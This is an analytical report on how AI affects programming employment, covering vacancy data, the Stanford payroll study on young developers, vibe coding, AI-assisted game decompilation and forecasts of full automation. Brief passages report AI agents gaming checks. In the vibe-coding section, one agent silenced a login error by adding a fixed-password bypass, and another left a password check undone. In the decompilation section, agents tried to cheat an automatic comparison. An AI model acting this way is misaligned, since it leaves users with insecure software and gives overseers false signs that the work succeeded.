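This could be very expensive for a small company. If a start-up earned $1 million and spent all of it on American programmers, it made no profit. But it could deduct only $100,000 that year, so it owed 21% tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000. It could deduct the rest in later years, but many start-ups couldn't wait. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work in the United States.

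Vacancies peaked in the year the rule took effect and bottomed out two months before Congress changed it. The rule probably made the American fall worse, but it can't be the main cause, because German vacancies fell just as far below their 2020 level without it. It also doesn't explain Indeed Hiring Lab's finding that vacancies recovered in other occupations exposed to AI too.

Companies can also offshore programming jobs to countries with lower wages. Vault, a careers site, cites this along with AI as a reason the number of computer programmers in the United States has declined. It is plausible for that occupation in particular, because a company can send a finished specification abroad more easily than the work of finding out what its customers need.

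This makes it hard to separate the effects of offshoring and AI. Both threaten people who write code to specifications more than people who design software, so the fall in computer programmers and the rise in developers could result from either. The bureau adds that developers increasingly do some of the more skilled work themselves. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether the same kind of job grew in India while it declined in the United States. The tax change gives companies less reason than before to send work abroad, because they must still spread their tax deductions for foreign development over fifteen years.

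AI can't explain how the fall began, but it may have changed what happened afterwards. When Indeed Hiring Lab compared occupations by how exposed they are to AI, it found that vacancies generally fell most in the most exposed occupations between May 2022 and May 2026, but generally rose most in those same occupations between May 2025 and May 2026. Hiring Lab suggests that AI may have switched from destroying jobs to creating them. Claude Code arrived just before the recovery, a coincidence that Hiring Lab says "cannot be ignored".

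This is the best evidence for Huang in the vacancy data, but it has a simpler explanation. The occupations exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, many of which boomed during the pandemic. Once employers no longer had surplus staff, vacancies had the most room to rise in the occupations where they had fallen furthest, whether or not AI helped. Indeed Hiring Lab did not control for such differences between occupations and acknowledges that other factors may be involved.

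AI may also have reduced hiring even while vacancies were rising. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) saw signs that companies were automating some routine work in software, media and marketing, but attributed prominent layoffs partly to a post-pandemic correction. The current recovery could have been larger without this automation.

Studies that look for large job losses from AI have mostly not found them. A report by Indeed and the employer-review site Glassdoor found little evidence that AI was eliminating jobs on a large scale, according to IBTimes Australia. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said that unemployment hardly differs between occupations that AI automates and others. Anthropic's research found that computer programmers had the highest exposure of any occupation, with people using AI for about 75% of their tasks, but their unemployment rate in 2025 was only 2.2%.

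However, a low unemployment rate doesn't rule out a substantial effect on the number of jobs. If the number of developers and testers had kept growing after 2022 as fast as in the previous three years, it would have reached about 2.13 million in May 2025, some 256,000 more than the actual number. Most of this shortfall is probably due to the end of an unsustainable boom. But if AI had kept 50,000 of these jobs from being created, there would have been no layoffs to announce, and many of the people who would have taken the jobs would now be working in other occupations.

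Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot comes closest to isolating AI's effect on hiring. It found a 7.6% drop in hiring but no detectable change in employment, which is what we would expect in the first year if AI slowly reduced the need for programmers. A company with 1,000 technical workers that normally hires 150 a year would hire 11 fewer, or about 1% of its staff. An effect of that size would be almost invisible in the national count after one year, but it would add up if it continued.

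## Are new programmers losing out to experienced ones?

In the United States, new programmers are losing out to experienced ones. In a large sample of American companies, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen sharply since late 2022, while the number aged 35 and over has grown. Companies mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing the ones they had. AI probably accounts for some of the decline, but much of it came before coding agents were widely used.

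### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed evidence comes from three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. Their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for companies with over 26 million American workers. It covers only companies that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these companies had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

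The economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a rating of how easily language models could automate an occupation's tasks. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and receptionists. The economists then compared how employment had changed in each group, separately for each age band.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. If the exposed groups had grown at the same rate as the others, they would now have 110 young workers for every 100 at the start, instead of 89. That 19% shortfall is the study's main result. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

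Measured the same way both times, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* makes the growth seem faster by comparing the 19% with a gap of 13% a year earlier. The 13% comes from the first version of the paper, released in August 2025, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a different method.

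The paper shows the fall for young developers in a chart but gives no figure in the text. Diario de León's *El empleo juvenil cae un 16% en las profesiones más expuestas*, a Spanish report on an earlier version of the paper, puts the fall at about 20% from a peak in late 2022, using data up to September 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the results monthly. In October 2026 it still found "large declines" for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers.

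This could have happened without companies dismissing anyone. Suppose a company has 40 developers aged 22 to 25. Ten turn 26 each year, and ten graduates replace them. If the company starts hiring only eight graduates a year, it will have 32 developers in this age band after four years, a fall of 20%. The payroll records fit this explanation, because young workers became less likely to leave exposed jobs after 2022, while companies hired fewer of them.

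Young workers who got jobs exposed to AI earned about as much as before. For a while, base pay rose somewhat faster for young developers than for older ones, perhaps because companies cut back most on their lowest-paid hires.

Graduates as a group did worse. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment among the graduates most exposed to AI fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. This is compatible with the Stanford result on pay, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers graduates' average pay but not developers'. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, considers the evidence for AI's role stronger now that researchers have linked college majors to earnings, but thinks the correction in tech hiring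 still matters.

### What employers advertise

Employers also favour experienced people in their job advertisements. Indeed Hiring Lab found that vacancies for senior roles across all occupations rose by 13.5% between January 2025 and May 2026, while those for entry-level roles fell by 6.3%. In early 2026, senior roles made up 69.3% of software development vacancies, the highest share of any field, compared with about 14% of all vacancies.

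As software vacancies recovered in the year to May 2026, senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase. If Indeed defines senior roles the same way in both analyses, they already made up about 69% of vacancies, so senior and other vacancies grew at almost the same rate. Most of the shift towards senior roles must have come earlier.

Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience requirements have tightened amid the tech hiring freeze* (2025) supports this. By early 2025, vacancies for senior and managerial tech jobs were 19% below their pre-pandemic level, but those for standard and junior jobs were 34% below. Between spring 2022 and spring 2025, the share of tech vacancies asking for at least five years' experience rose from 37% to 42%. The share asking for two to four years fell from 46% to 40%, according to Fortune (2026). The share of all other vacancies barely changed, from 17% to 18%, so people with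 a few years' experience lost ground as well as complete beginners.

Employers may ask for more experience simply because they can get it. Laura Ullrich of Indeed told Fortune that it is an employer's market, and asked why a company would hire a beginner if it could get somebody with several years' experience. Indeed Hiring Lab found that in May 2026, 49% of applications from people with ten or more years' experience went to entry-level roles. That figure covers all occupations, and the share may be lower in software.

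Some technical specialisms have also done worse than others. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) compared vacancies in four of them in early 2026:

| Specialism | Change over the past year | Change since February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | +0.8% | −31.8% |
| Data and analytics | −10.1% | −40.1% |
| IT infrastructure, operations and support | −13.5% | −35.2% |
| IT systems and solutions | −14.3% | −32.2% |

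Vacancies for software developers had stopped falling, but those for data analysts and support staff were still falling. So a beginner who can't find a developer job can't easily start in a related field such as IT support.

### Why AI could favour experienced programmers

Junior programmers often get small, clearly defined tasks. Suppose a bank wants to add a second phone number to its customer form. A senior programmer spends half an hour describing the change, a junior takes a day to make it, and the senior spends another half-hour checking it. A coding agent can make the change from the same description in ten minutes, so the bank still needs an hour of the senior's time but no longer needs a junior for the task.

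Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at replacing codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and manuals. It is worse at replacing tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, such as knowing which old part of the bank's system tends to break when someone changes the form. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge.

The economists used Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude to test whether the way people use AI matters. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if someone hands over a whole task or has Claude fix errors until the task is done. It counts a conversation as augmentation, which the economists call complementary use, if someone learns from Claude, has it check their work or refines a draft with it.

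Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell most in occupations with a lot of automation. One standard deviation more automation was associated with about 10% lower employment growth for these workers, but hardly any difference for workers over 40. More use of AI to complement workers was associated with about 2% higher employment growth for workers over 40 and no clear difference for the youngest.

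This is the study's best evidence that AI itself plays a role, because higher interest rates or a general hiring slump wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. The direct test of codified knowledge is weaker. The economists had an AI model score 7,514 job titles, and their instructions gave programming as an example of codified knowledge, so programming jobs were likely to score high. The link between codified knowledge and falling youth employment also stops being statistically significant once the economists account for how many workers in an occupation have degrees.

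Trials of AI assistants seem to suggest that beginners benefit most. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that an assistant in a call centre raised novices' output by 30% but did nothing for the most skilled staff. Early trials of GitHub Copilot found a similar pattern among programmers. But those assistants needed a person to work with them. A tool that makes junior programmers faster can make them more attractive to employers, while an agent that does the whole task gives employers less reason to hire them.

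### How much of the fall did AI cause?

The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers had already reached 15% in July 2025, five months after Anthropic released Claude Code and before the surge in agent use on GitHub that December. So coding agents can account for little more than the four percentage points added since. If AI caused most of the rest, it did so through chatbots and tools like the early Copilot, which could do much less of a junior programmer's job than agents can.

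SIEPR notes that AI models were very limited in 2022 and cites two papers that found that hiring in exposed occupations was falling before ChatGPT's release but after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added their broadest set of controls in an earlier update, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab itself says the earlier declines probably had other causes. Because the 19% gap is measured from November 2022, it includes some of those earlier declines and overstates the effect of AI.

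Frank, Sabet and colleagues make the same objection about timing in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment in earlier years, but they now acknowledge that it had. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and it has since lost about 30.

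They reply that the first 13 points of the loss only reversed the pandemic boom, and that this reversal was complete by November 2022. The other 17 points came later, and the gap was still growing in 2026. This is a good reply, because a simple correction should have stopped once employment was back to normal. Pandemic overhiring also becomes a less convincing explanation each year.

Controlling for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates hardly changes the estimated fall. However, the economists had to use a pre-2020 measure of this reaction that mostly reflects goods-producing industries. It may miss software start-ups that stopped hiring when investors' money became scarce.

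Beginners are harder to train when their colleagues work from home, so companies may prefer experienced workers. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the calculation with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring and remote work didn't. Nobody has yet explained why the results differ.

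The estimated fall for the youngest workers shrinks from 18% to 9% when the economists account for the share of graduates in each occupation. This may be because something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as lost learning during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, this adjustment removes part of the effect the economists want to measure.

The gap is just as large when the economists leave out computer occupations, so a slump in tech hiring can't explain the result for young workers in general. But excluding developers from the data can't show why young developers lost ground. For them, the end of the pandemic hiring boom remains a serious alternative explanation to AI.

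The evidence is also weaker when the economists compare jobs within the same company, which cancels out anything that affects all its staff, such as a hiring freeze. In the first version of the paper, employment of young workers in the most exposed group, which includes developers, fell by about 11% relative to the least exposed. With improved data and the same method, the fall is about 5%, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. In the second most exposed group, the fall is still about 12%. Older workers show no clear change in these comparisons.

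Companies in the ADP sample aren't typical of the whole economy either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13% in the sample but only 2% in a large national survey. This is less of a problem for programmers, because many of them work in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23% in the sample and 21% in the survey.

### Other studies

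Studies that find no effect mostly look at workers of all ages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. SIEPR reports that one study found employment grew by 10% over two years at companies that adopted AI, though growing companies may be the ones most willing to buy AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) mentions research by Johnston and Makridis that links AI exposure to higher employment in US industries up to 2024.

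Studies that look at young workers separately usually find a fall in employment or hiring. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) used a government household survey and found that employment fell roughly 8% among workers under 30 in affected occupations. Unemployment among them didn't rise, so fewer young people were probably entering these occupations. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that companies that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22% from 2023. A British study in the *International AI Safety Report* also found slower hiring at companies with high AI exposure, especially for junior positions.

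Several data sources show that young workers have lost ground in occupations exposed to AI. They differ on how much AI contributed, and none of these studies isolates its effect on junior programmers. AI plausibly caused part of the decline since 2024, but is much less likely to have contributed in 2022 and 2023.

### Where will experienced programmers come from?

The total number of programmers can grow while beginners struggle, because beginners are a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the Stanford sample in November 2022. If their share among developers was similar, losing 20% of them would reduce the total by only 1.5%, and 1.6% growth among older developers would offset that. According to The Indian Express, Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post he increasingly worries that total employment will hold up while beginners find it harder and harder to get hired.

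This can't continue forever, because experienced programmers start as beginners. Suppose a country has 40,000 programmers who each work for 40 years, so 1,000 start and 1,000 retire each year. If employers hire only 800 beginners a year, the number of programmers with more than ten years' experience stays at 30,000 for the first ten years. It then falls by 200 a year, to 28,000 after twenty years. Employers might not notice the problem for a decade, and would then need another decade to train replacements.

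A single company has little reason to prevent this. If it pays for a beginner's training, a competitor can hire that person away three years later. Juniors used to cover part of the cost by fixing simple bugs while they learned. If an AI agent can fix those bugs for less, the company loses more money on each beginner and has a stronger incentive to leave the training to others.

A shortage of experienced programmers isn't certain. If their pay rose, companies would have a reason to train their own again, and agents might help beginners learn faster. Employers may also need fewer experienced programmers if AI takes over more of their work.

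### Is Huang's advice any use to beginners?

Huang advised young people in Berlin to become expert users of AI and learn to direct agents. The Stanford results give this advice only limited support. Complementary use of AI was associated with job growth for workers over 40 but with no clear difference for those aged 22 to 25. But these results compare occupations rather than individuals, so a graduate who is unusually good with agents may still beat other applicants.

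ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, gives similar advice. According to the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes, she doesn't want the figures to put young people off occupations exposed to AI. She thinks they should move from tasks that AI automates to more complex work that AI helps with, and learn from senior colleagues to get there faster. She also wants employers to train them for that work. However, graduates need a job before they can learn from senior colleagues.

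Huang's advice doesn't consider whom employers will hire. Experienced programmers can learn to use Claude Code too, and they are more likely to notice when it has misunderstood the task or broken something else. Skill with agents is worth having, but it doesn't replace the experience that employers now ask for in most software vacancies. A beginner may gain more by using agents to build and maintain a program that other people depend on, since this provides some of that experience without an employer.

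## Are more people outside the profession writing programs?

More people outside the profession are almost certainly making programs, and tens of millions have probably at least tried. If Huang meant everyone who writes programs, as ynet's wording suggests, and if describing a program to an AI counts as writing it, his prediction has probably already come true. We know much less about how many of these people finish a program that others can safely use.

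### From a request to a working program

Most newcomers probably use vibe coding, making software by describing it to an AI in ordinary language, without writing or closely reading the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025 for his own casual projects, according to Al Jazeera's *فايب كودينغ .. حين يصبح الجميع مطورين فمن يستخدم ما نبنيه؟* *Explaining vibe coding* (Rijo, 2026) says the defining feature is that nobody reviews the code line by line. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) uses the term more broadly, including professionals who check what the AI writes.

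Suppose the secretary of a tennis club wants members to book courts online. She opens an app builder, a website where an AI agent makes programs on request. She types that members should log in with an email address and a password, see which courts are free, and book up to two hours a week. The agent creates the pages, a database of members and bookings, and the program that connects them. When she tests the site a few minutes later, her booking appears on the wrong day. She describes the problem, and the agent finds and corrects an error in how the program handles time zones. She publishes the site and sends the link to 200 members.

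The secretary can only test what she can see. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes a real application, already online, with a similar login. The agent had put off checking passwords because the database had nowhere to store them yet. It left a note in the code to add the check later but never did, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that person. If the tennis club's site had the same fault, the secretary's own login would work, and she would notice the problem only if she happened to type a wrong password.

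An agent can also cause problems when it tries to fix an error. In another case, a login service produced an error, and the agent bypassed it by adding a second login method with a fixed password. The error disappeared, so the application seemed to work.

### How many people do it?

The most direct evidence is a May 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, reported in All About Cookies' *New Study Reveals Americans are Falling Behind with AI* (2026), in which 57% had heard of vibe coding and 13% had tried it. The survey counts people, so the activity of AI agents can't inflate its figures. If the sample were representative, 13% would be about 35 million Americans, or about sixteen times the number employed in the five programming occupations. Even if the true share were a third as high, most of those who had tried vibe coding would have to be from outside the profession.

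However, the sample may contain too many enthusiasts. Base44, which sells an app builder, helped run the survey, and 83% of the respondents used AI every week. A person who typed one request and gave up would also count as having tried it.

A second survey, Zapier's *34% of people shipping software using AI tools*, covers about 800 Americans who had made or released software with AI at work. About a third had never taken a college programming course or worked as a developer. In the past year, 49% of this group had released at least four tools, most often for analysing data or collecting it through forms. The survey covers only people who already build software, so it doesn't show what share of all employees do. The share from outside the profession is probably higher than a third, because an accountant who took one programming course twenty years ago counts as having a programming background.

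Surveys of the developer population used to find fairly few amateurs. SlashData's estimates for early 2025 imply about 11 million students and hobbyists worldwide. A year later Lovable, a single app builder, reported more than 8 million users and over 100,000 new applications a day, according to Deng and colleagues. The user count probably includes everyone who signed up, including professionals and people who never came back. Agents greatly inflate the application count, since a user who starts over three times has made three applications.

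GitHub had more than 180 million accounts in October 2025, according to heise online's *GitHub*, and more than 225 million a year later, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. Accounts grew by about a quarter, as they had the year before, so the surge in agents since December 2025 did not raise the growth rate. But many beginners don't need GitHub, because an app builder can store and publish their programs for them.

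The United States has 38.3 million GitHub accounts, about eighteen for every person in the five programming occupations, so unless professionals have many accounts each, they own only a small share. AI agents inflate the number of accounts far less than the number of commits, because agents usually work through their owner's account and GitHub excludes bots it can identify.

Many accounts are inactive, though. GitHub forecasts that TypeScript and Python, its most popular languages, will each have about 13 million monthly contributors in September 2027. Even if nobody used more than one language, the ten most popular would have fewer than 50 million contributors in total, less than a quarter of today's accounts. Growth in active users is therefore more informative. TypeScript gained 3.62 million monthly contributors in the year to September 2026, and Python 3.23 million. Bhatia, in *We see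 more developers building and pushing way more projects*, quotes GitHub's Kyle Daigle as saying that many people are taking their first steps in coding there, but neither he nor the report gives a number.

GitHub also sorted a sample of public projects by industry. The number of projects related to mining, oil and gas had grown about 65-fold since 2022, and the number related to construction 17- or 18-fold. Because these figures count projects rather than people, the growth might come from geologists and site managers who have taken up programming, or from software companies that write for those industries.

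New apps are the weakest measure of how many people write programs, because one person with an AI agent can publish twenty apps, and the total can double without any new programmers. Developers released about 560,000 apps on Apple's App Store in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, according to estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). Downloads rose by only 2% (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*).

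*KI-App-Flut*, a German report from November, gives an even larger figure of 378,000 submissions a week, handled by about 500 reviewers at Apple. That is roughly eighteen times the weekly number of new apps earlier in the year, so most submissions must be updates or repeated attempts. The report also notes that an app for a family or a club doesn't need a public store page. App store figures therefore miss many of the programs amateurs are most likely to make.

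### Rebuilding old video games

Companies sell games as machine code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. For years, hobbyists have decompiled old games, reconstructing readable source code so they can study the games, change them or run them on newer machines. In the strictest version of decompilation, the new code must produce the same file as the original, byte for byte.

Reconstructing a game's source code used to take teams of volunteers years. One team started on the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee in July 2020 and finished more than six years later with the help of OpenAI's Astra model, according to PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код культового файтинга Super Smash Bros. Melee полностью декомпилировали*. PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей* reports that one enthusiast, Aditya Singh, used agents to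 rebuild a test version of Resident Evil 4, with over 523,000 lines of code, in less than seven days.

The comparison exaggerates what AI did alone. Singh had a file with the original names of the game's functions, the small units that make up a program. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* notes that many recent successes completed work that volunteers had spent five or six years on.

The task also suits agents unusually well because a computer can check every result against the original. Maurice Heumann, a developer, rebuilt a 2009 Call of Duty game with up to 17 agents. In the first month, before he added such a check, the agents wrote code that was easy to read but wrong, and an agent assigned to review it didn't stop them. He then added an automatic comparison with the original, which the agents tried to cheat. After three months, 83% of the functions matched, according to Tom's Hardware's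 *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. Heumann estimated the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, but at least $200,000 at per-token prices. Few hobbyists could afford such a project without flat-rate subscriptions.

These successes also damaged the community that made them possible. On 15 October 2026 Luke Street announced that he was closing decomp.dev, the site he created in 2024 to track projects' progress. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes him as writing that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". People were copying unfinished projects and completing them with AI against their founders' wishes, or rushing out PC versions that barely worked. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* adds that Street didn't want to ban AI projects, because their standards vary and he thought one hobbyist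 shouldn't decide which were acceptable.

The case is mixed evidence for Huang's claim. Street says that anyone with an AI subscription can now produce a basic PC version of a game, and that the attention has brought in newcomers who sincerely want to learn. But a project that once occupied dozens of volunteers for years may now take one person a week, so fewer people can learn by contributing to someone else's project. The most impressive results also came from people who knew how to set up and supervise the agents, so those results are weak evidence of what complete beginners can do.

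### Is the software safe and maintainable?

The tennis club has no original program to compare its booking site with, and neither do most people who build something new. Deng and colleagues found that applications written mostly by AI often have security flaws. They collected 9,041 applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code and randomly chose 200 of those that were online. AI systems searched these for flaws, and two researchers checked the results. They confirmed 1,186 exploitable flaws, with at least one in 91% of the applications, and rated about two-thirds of the flaws as high or critical.

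More than half of the flaws broke a rule that the user hadn't stated, such as that the program should store passwords in scrambled form. Professionals know such rules and can ask for them or check the code, but the secretary doesn't know that she needs to ask.

This is strong evidence that AI-written applications are often insecure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of inexperience. The researchers selected applications by how much AI had written, so professional programmers may have made some of them. They also didn't audit human-written applications in the same way, so we can't tell how much worse the AI-written ones are.

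In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues recreated the situations in which 70 of the flaws had arisen and gave an agent the same tasks. With a short request of the kind a beginner might write, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11%. A detailed request full of technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions literally and used less judgement of its own. OpenAI's more powerful GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra. App builders could add the request for production-ready code automatically, so beginners' software may become safer without beginners learning anything about security.

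There is less evidence about upkeep. In half of the 9,041 projects, the first and last saved changes were no more than about eight days apart. Some projects were probably finished and others very new, but a website that nobody updates gradually becomes less safe as people discover flaws in the components it uses. *The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering* (2026) reports an experiment in which vibe coding was 27% faster than traditional coding but produced more complicated code that was harder to maintain. Among Zapier's builders without a programming background, 54% said their tools were still in use, but they were describing their own work, and the survey doesn't show who will repair the tools if they leave the company.

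### More work for professionals, or less?

A program written by someone outside the profession can replace one that a professional would have been paid to write, or it can create repair work for professionals later. It can also make no difference to them, because nobody would have paid for it.

Suppose an insurance company's staff make 100 programs. Ten of them replace projects that would each have taken a professional programmer 20 days, so professionals lose 200 days of work. If 30 of the 100 programs later need five days of professional repair each, professionals gain 150 days, for a net loss of 50. If 50 need repair, they gain 250 days, for a net gain of 50. No one seems to have measured what share of such programs replace professional work or what share need professional repair, so we can't say which case is closer to reality.

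Many programs probably belong to the third group. Tudino's *You don't have to be a developer to benefit from vibe coding* reports that Daniel Patterson, a sales engineer at the telecoms company Verizon, used vibe coding to make a design tool for sales and later a dashboard. He didn't become a developer, and a company may never give a developer time to build one salesman's dashboard. But if the company would otherwise have bought a similar product from a software company, programmers there would lose some income.

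There are early signs of this kind of replacement. Reforged Labs, which sold game studios a service for making video advertisements with AI, is closing after three years. Its chief executive, Robert Huynh, expects that customers will soon be able to build much of the product themselves, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Reforged Labs shuts down*. He also said the market was small, so AI wasn't the only reason for the closure. He called these customers some of the most sophisticated teams in gaming, so the people building it may be professional programmers at the studios. Koebler also reports that people who sell software by subscription see their opportunities shrinking as AI-made copies of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs appear.

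It is also plausible that programmers will be hired to repair tools built by people outside the profession. More than half of Zapier's builders without a programming background make tools for customers or the public, where a failure is expensive. Zapier says many of them get stuck connecting a tool to their company's other systems. But Zapier sells a product that makes these connections, so it has an interest in stressing the problem, and a company that buys the product may not need to hire a programmer. Agents can also do some of the repairs. In Deng and colleagues' study, AI systems did most of the searching for flaws, although people still had to confirm them.

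Spreadsheets are the best historical comparison. Office workers have written spreadsheet formulas since VisiCalc appeared in 1979. Writing a formula is a simple kind of programming, because the formula tells a computer what to do with whatever numbers are entered. Few of these workers became professional programmers, but the profession grew for decades while hundreds of millions of people used spreadsheets, so amateur programming doesn't have to shrink it.

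Spreadsheets also show that amateur tools can end up being used for jobs they don't suit. In 2020 Public Health England left nearly 16,000 positive Covid tests out of its daily figures because the old Excel file format it used ran out of rows.

But the comparison is less reassuring for programmers than it seems. Spreadsheets are good for budgets and lists, but a company that wanted an online shop or a booking system still had to pay someone to write it. Vibe coding produces this kind of software, and 96% of the applications that Deng and colleagues collected were web applications. The tennis club's secretary could always keep the bookings in a spreadsheet, but now she can also make the website that the club might once have paid a programmer to build.

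## Could AI take over the whole of a programmer's job?

AI can't yet do the whole of a professional programmer's job. If it becomes able to, Huang's argument will fail however much demand for software grows, because the argument depends on people remaining necessary for some part of the work. As his distinction between task and purpose implies, programmers do more than write code, but AI could learn the rest too. If it could also choose, specify, check and maintain software for less than people charge, companies could meet any growth in demand without employing programmers.

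A dental practice might lose money when patients miss appointments. An AI agent with access to the calendar could detect the problem, propose a reminder program, write and test it, and repair it when the phone company changes its text message service. The dentist would approve the idea and pay the bill. If the price fell far enough, the practice might order a hundred more programs, none of which would require a programmer. In the employment formula, the human time per unit of software would then reach zero.

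Something similar has happened before. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, for example at an observatory. The world now does far more arithmetic, but employers pay almost nobody to do it by hand.

People could in principle keep programming by charging less than AI does, but AI's price would limit their pay. If an agent can do a programmer's day of work for $40, the programmer can charge only about $40 a day, unless customers prefer a human for reasons other than price. Programmers' pay would hold up only if computing stayed scarce and expensive.

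Coding agents are not yet an obviously cheap substitute for a programmer when they are used heavily. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, about four times the average pay of an American software developer. However, OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its list prices, and its researchers may get much more done than one developer would.

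### Who predicts it, and when?

Amodei has made the best-known forecasts. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing nearly all of it within twelve. HNGN's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could make software engineers obsolete within 12 months* (2026) reports that the 90% forecast proved right for Anthropic, but that AI wrote only 25 to 40% of the code at other software companies. HNGN gives no source for these estimates, but even at Google, AI's share was 75% in 2026, so the forecast was too early for the industry as a whole.

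It also wasn't a forecast that programmers would be unnecessary. At Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code. They still had jobs, which he described as letting the model write the code, editing the result and doing "the things around it".

In the same conversation he made a much bolder prediction. Sengupta, in *Anthropic CEO's chilling prediction*, quotes him as saying that "we might be six to twelve months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish. He began with "I think… I don't know", so it was more a guess than a promise. The twelve months end on 20 January 2027. "All" looks wrong, since OpenAI wrote in November that humans are "still central" to its work. Whether "most" is right depends on whether we count tasks or hours, because agents may finish most of the small jobs in an engineer's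 week and still fail at the few large ones that take up most of the time.

That same month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" could be one to two years away, or considerably further. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including programming, that can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies. Such a system could do a programmer's job by definition, so if the shorter timeline is right, the whole job could be automatable by early 2028. In July 2026 the Indian newspaper Madhyamam reported Amodei's view that coding will disappear first, followed by software engineering.

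In May 2025, Dario Amodei warned that half of junior office jobs could disappear within one to five years. By June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11%. Half the jobs therefore did not disappear within one year, but they still could by 2030.

Other people in the industry have made forecasts that sound alike but predict different things. In 2023 Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the AI company Stability AI, said there would be no programmers in five years, which is a forecast about people's jobs in 2028. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, was forecasting what AI could do when he said on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025 that his company would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. He was too early, at least judging by OpenAI's agents, which still failed at about three-quarters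 of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026.

Adam Wolff, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote on X in November 2025 that software engineering might be "done" as soon as the first half of 2026. But he added that the hard part was working out what to build, and that models weren't close to doing some other parts, such as system design. Ryan Dahl, who created Node.js, a widely used tool for running programs, wrote that "the era of humans writing code is over", but said in the same post that engineers still had work to do. HNGN reports that Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, went further in February 2026 and advised developers to start considering other livelihoods.

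### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizon is the best-known evidence that AI is moving from writing code towards doing larger pieces of work. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

To measure it, METR has skilled people do a set of tasks and records how long they take. For one of them, speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip, a specialist needs about eight hours, according to the programming blog emptysqua.re. AI models then attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve to each model's results, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. If the horizon is *H*, the chance of completing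 a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵏ)

where *k* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

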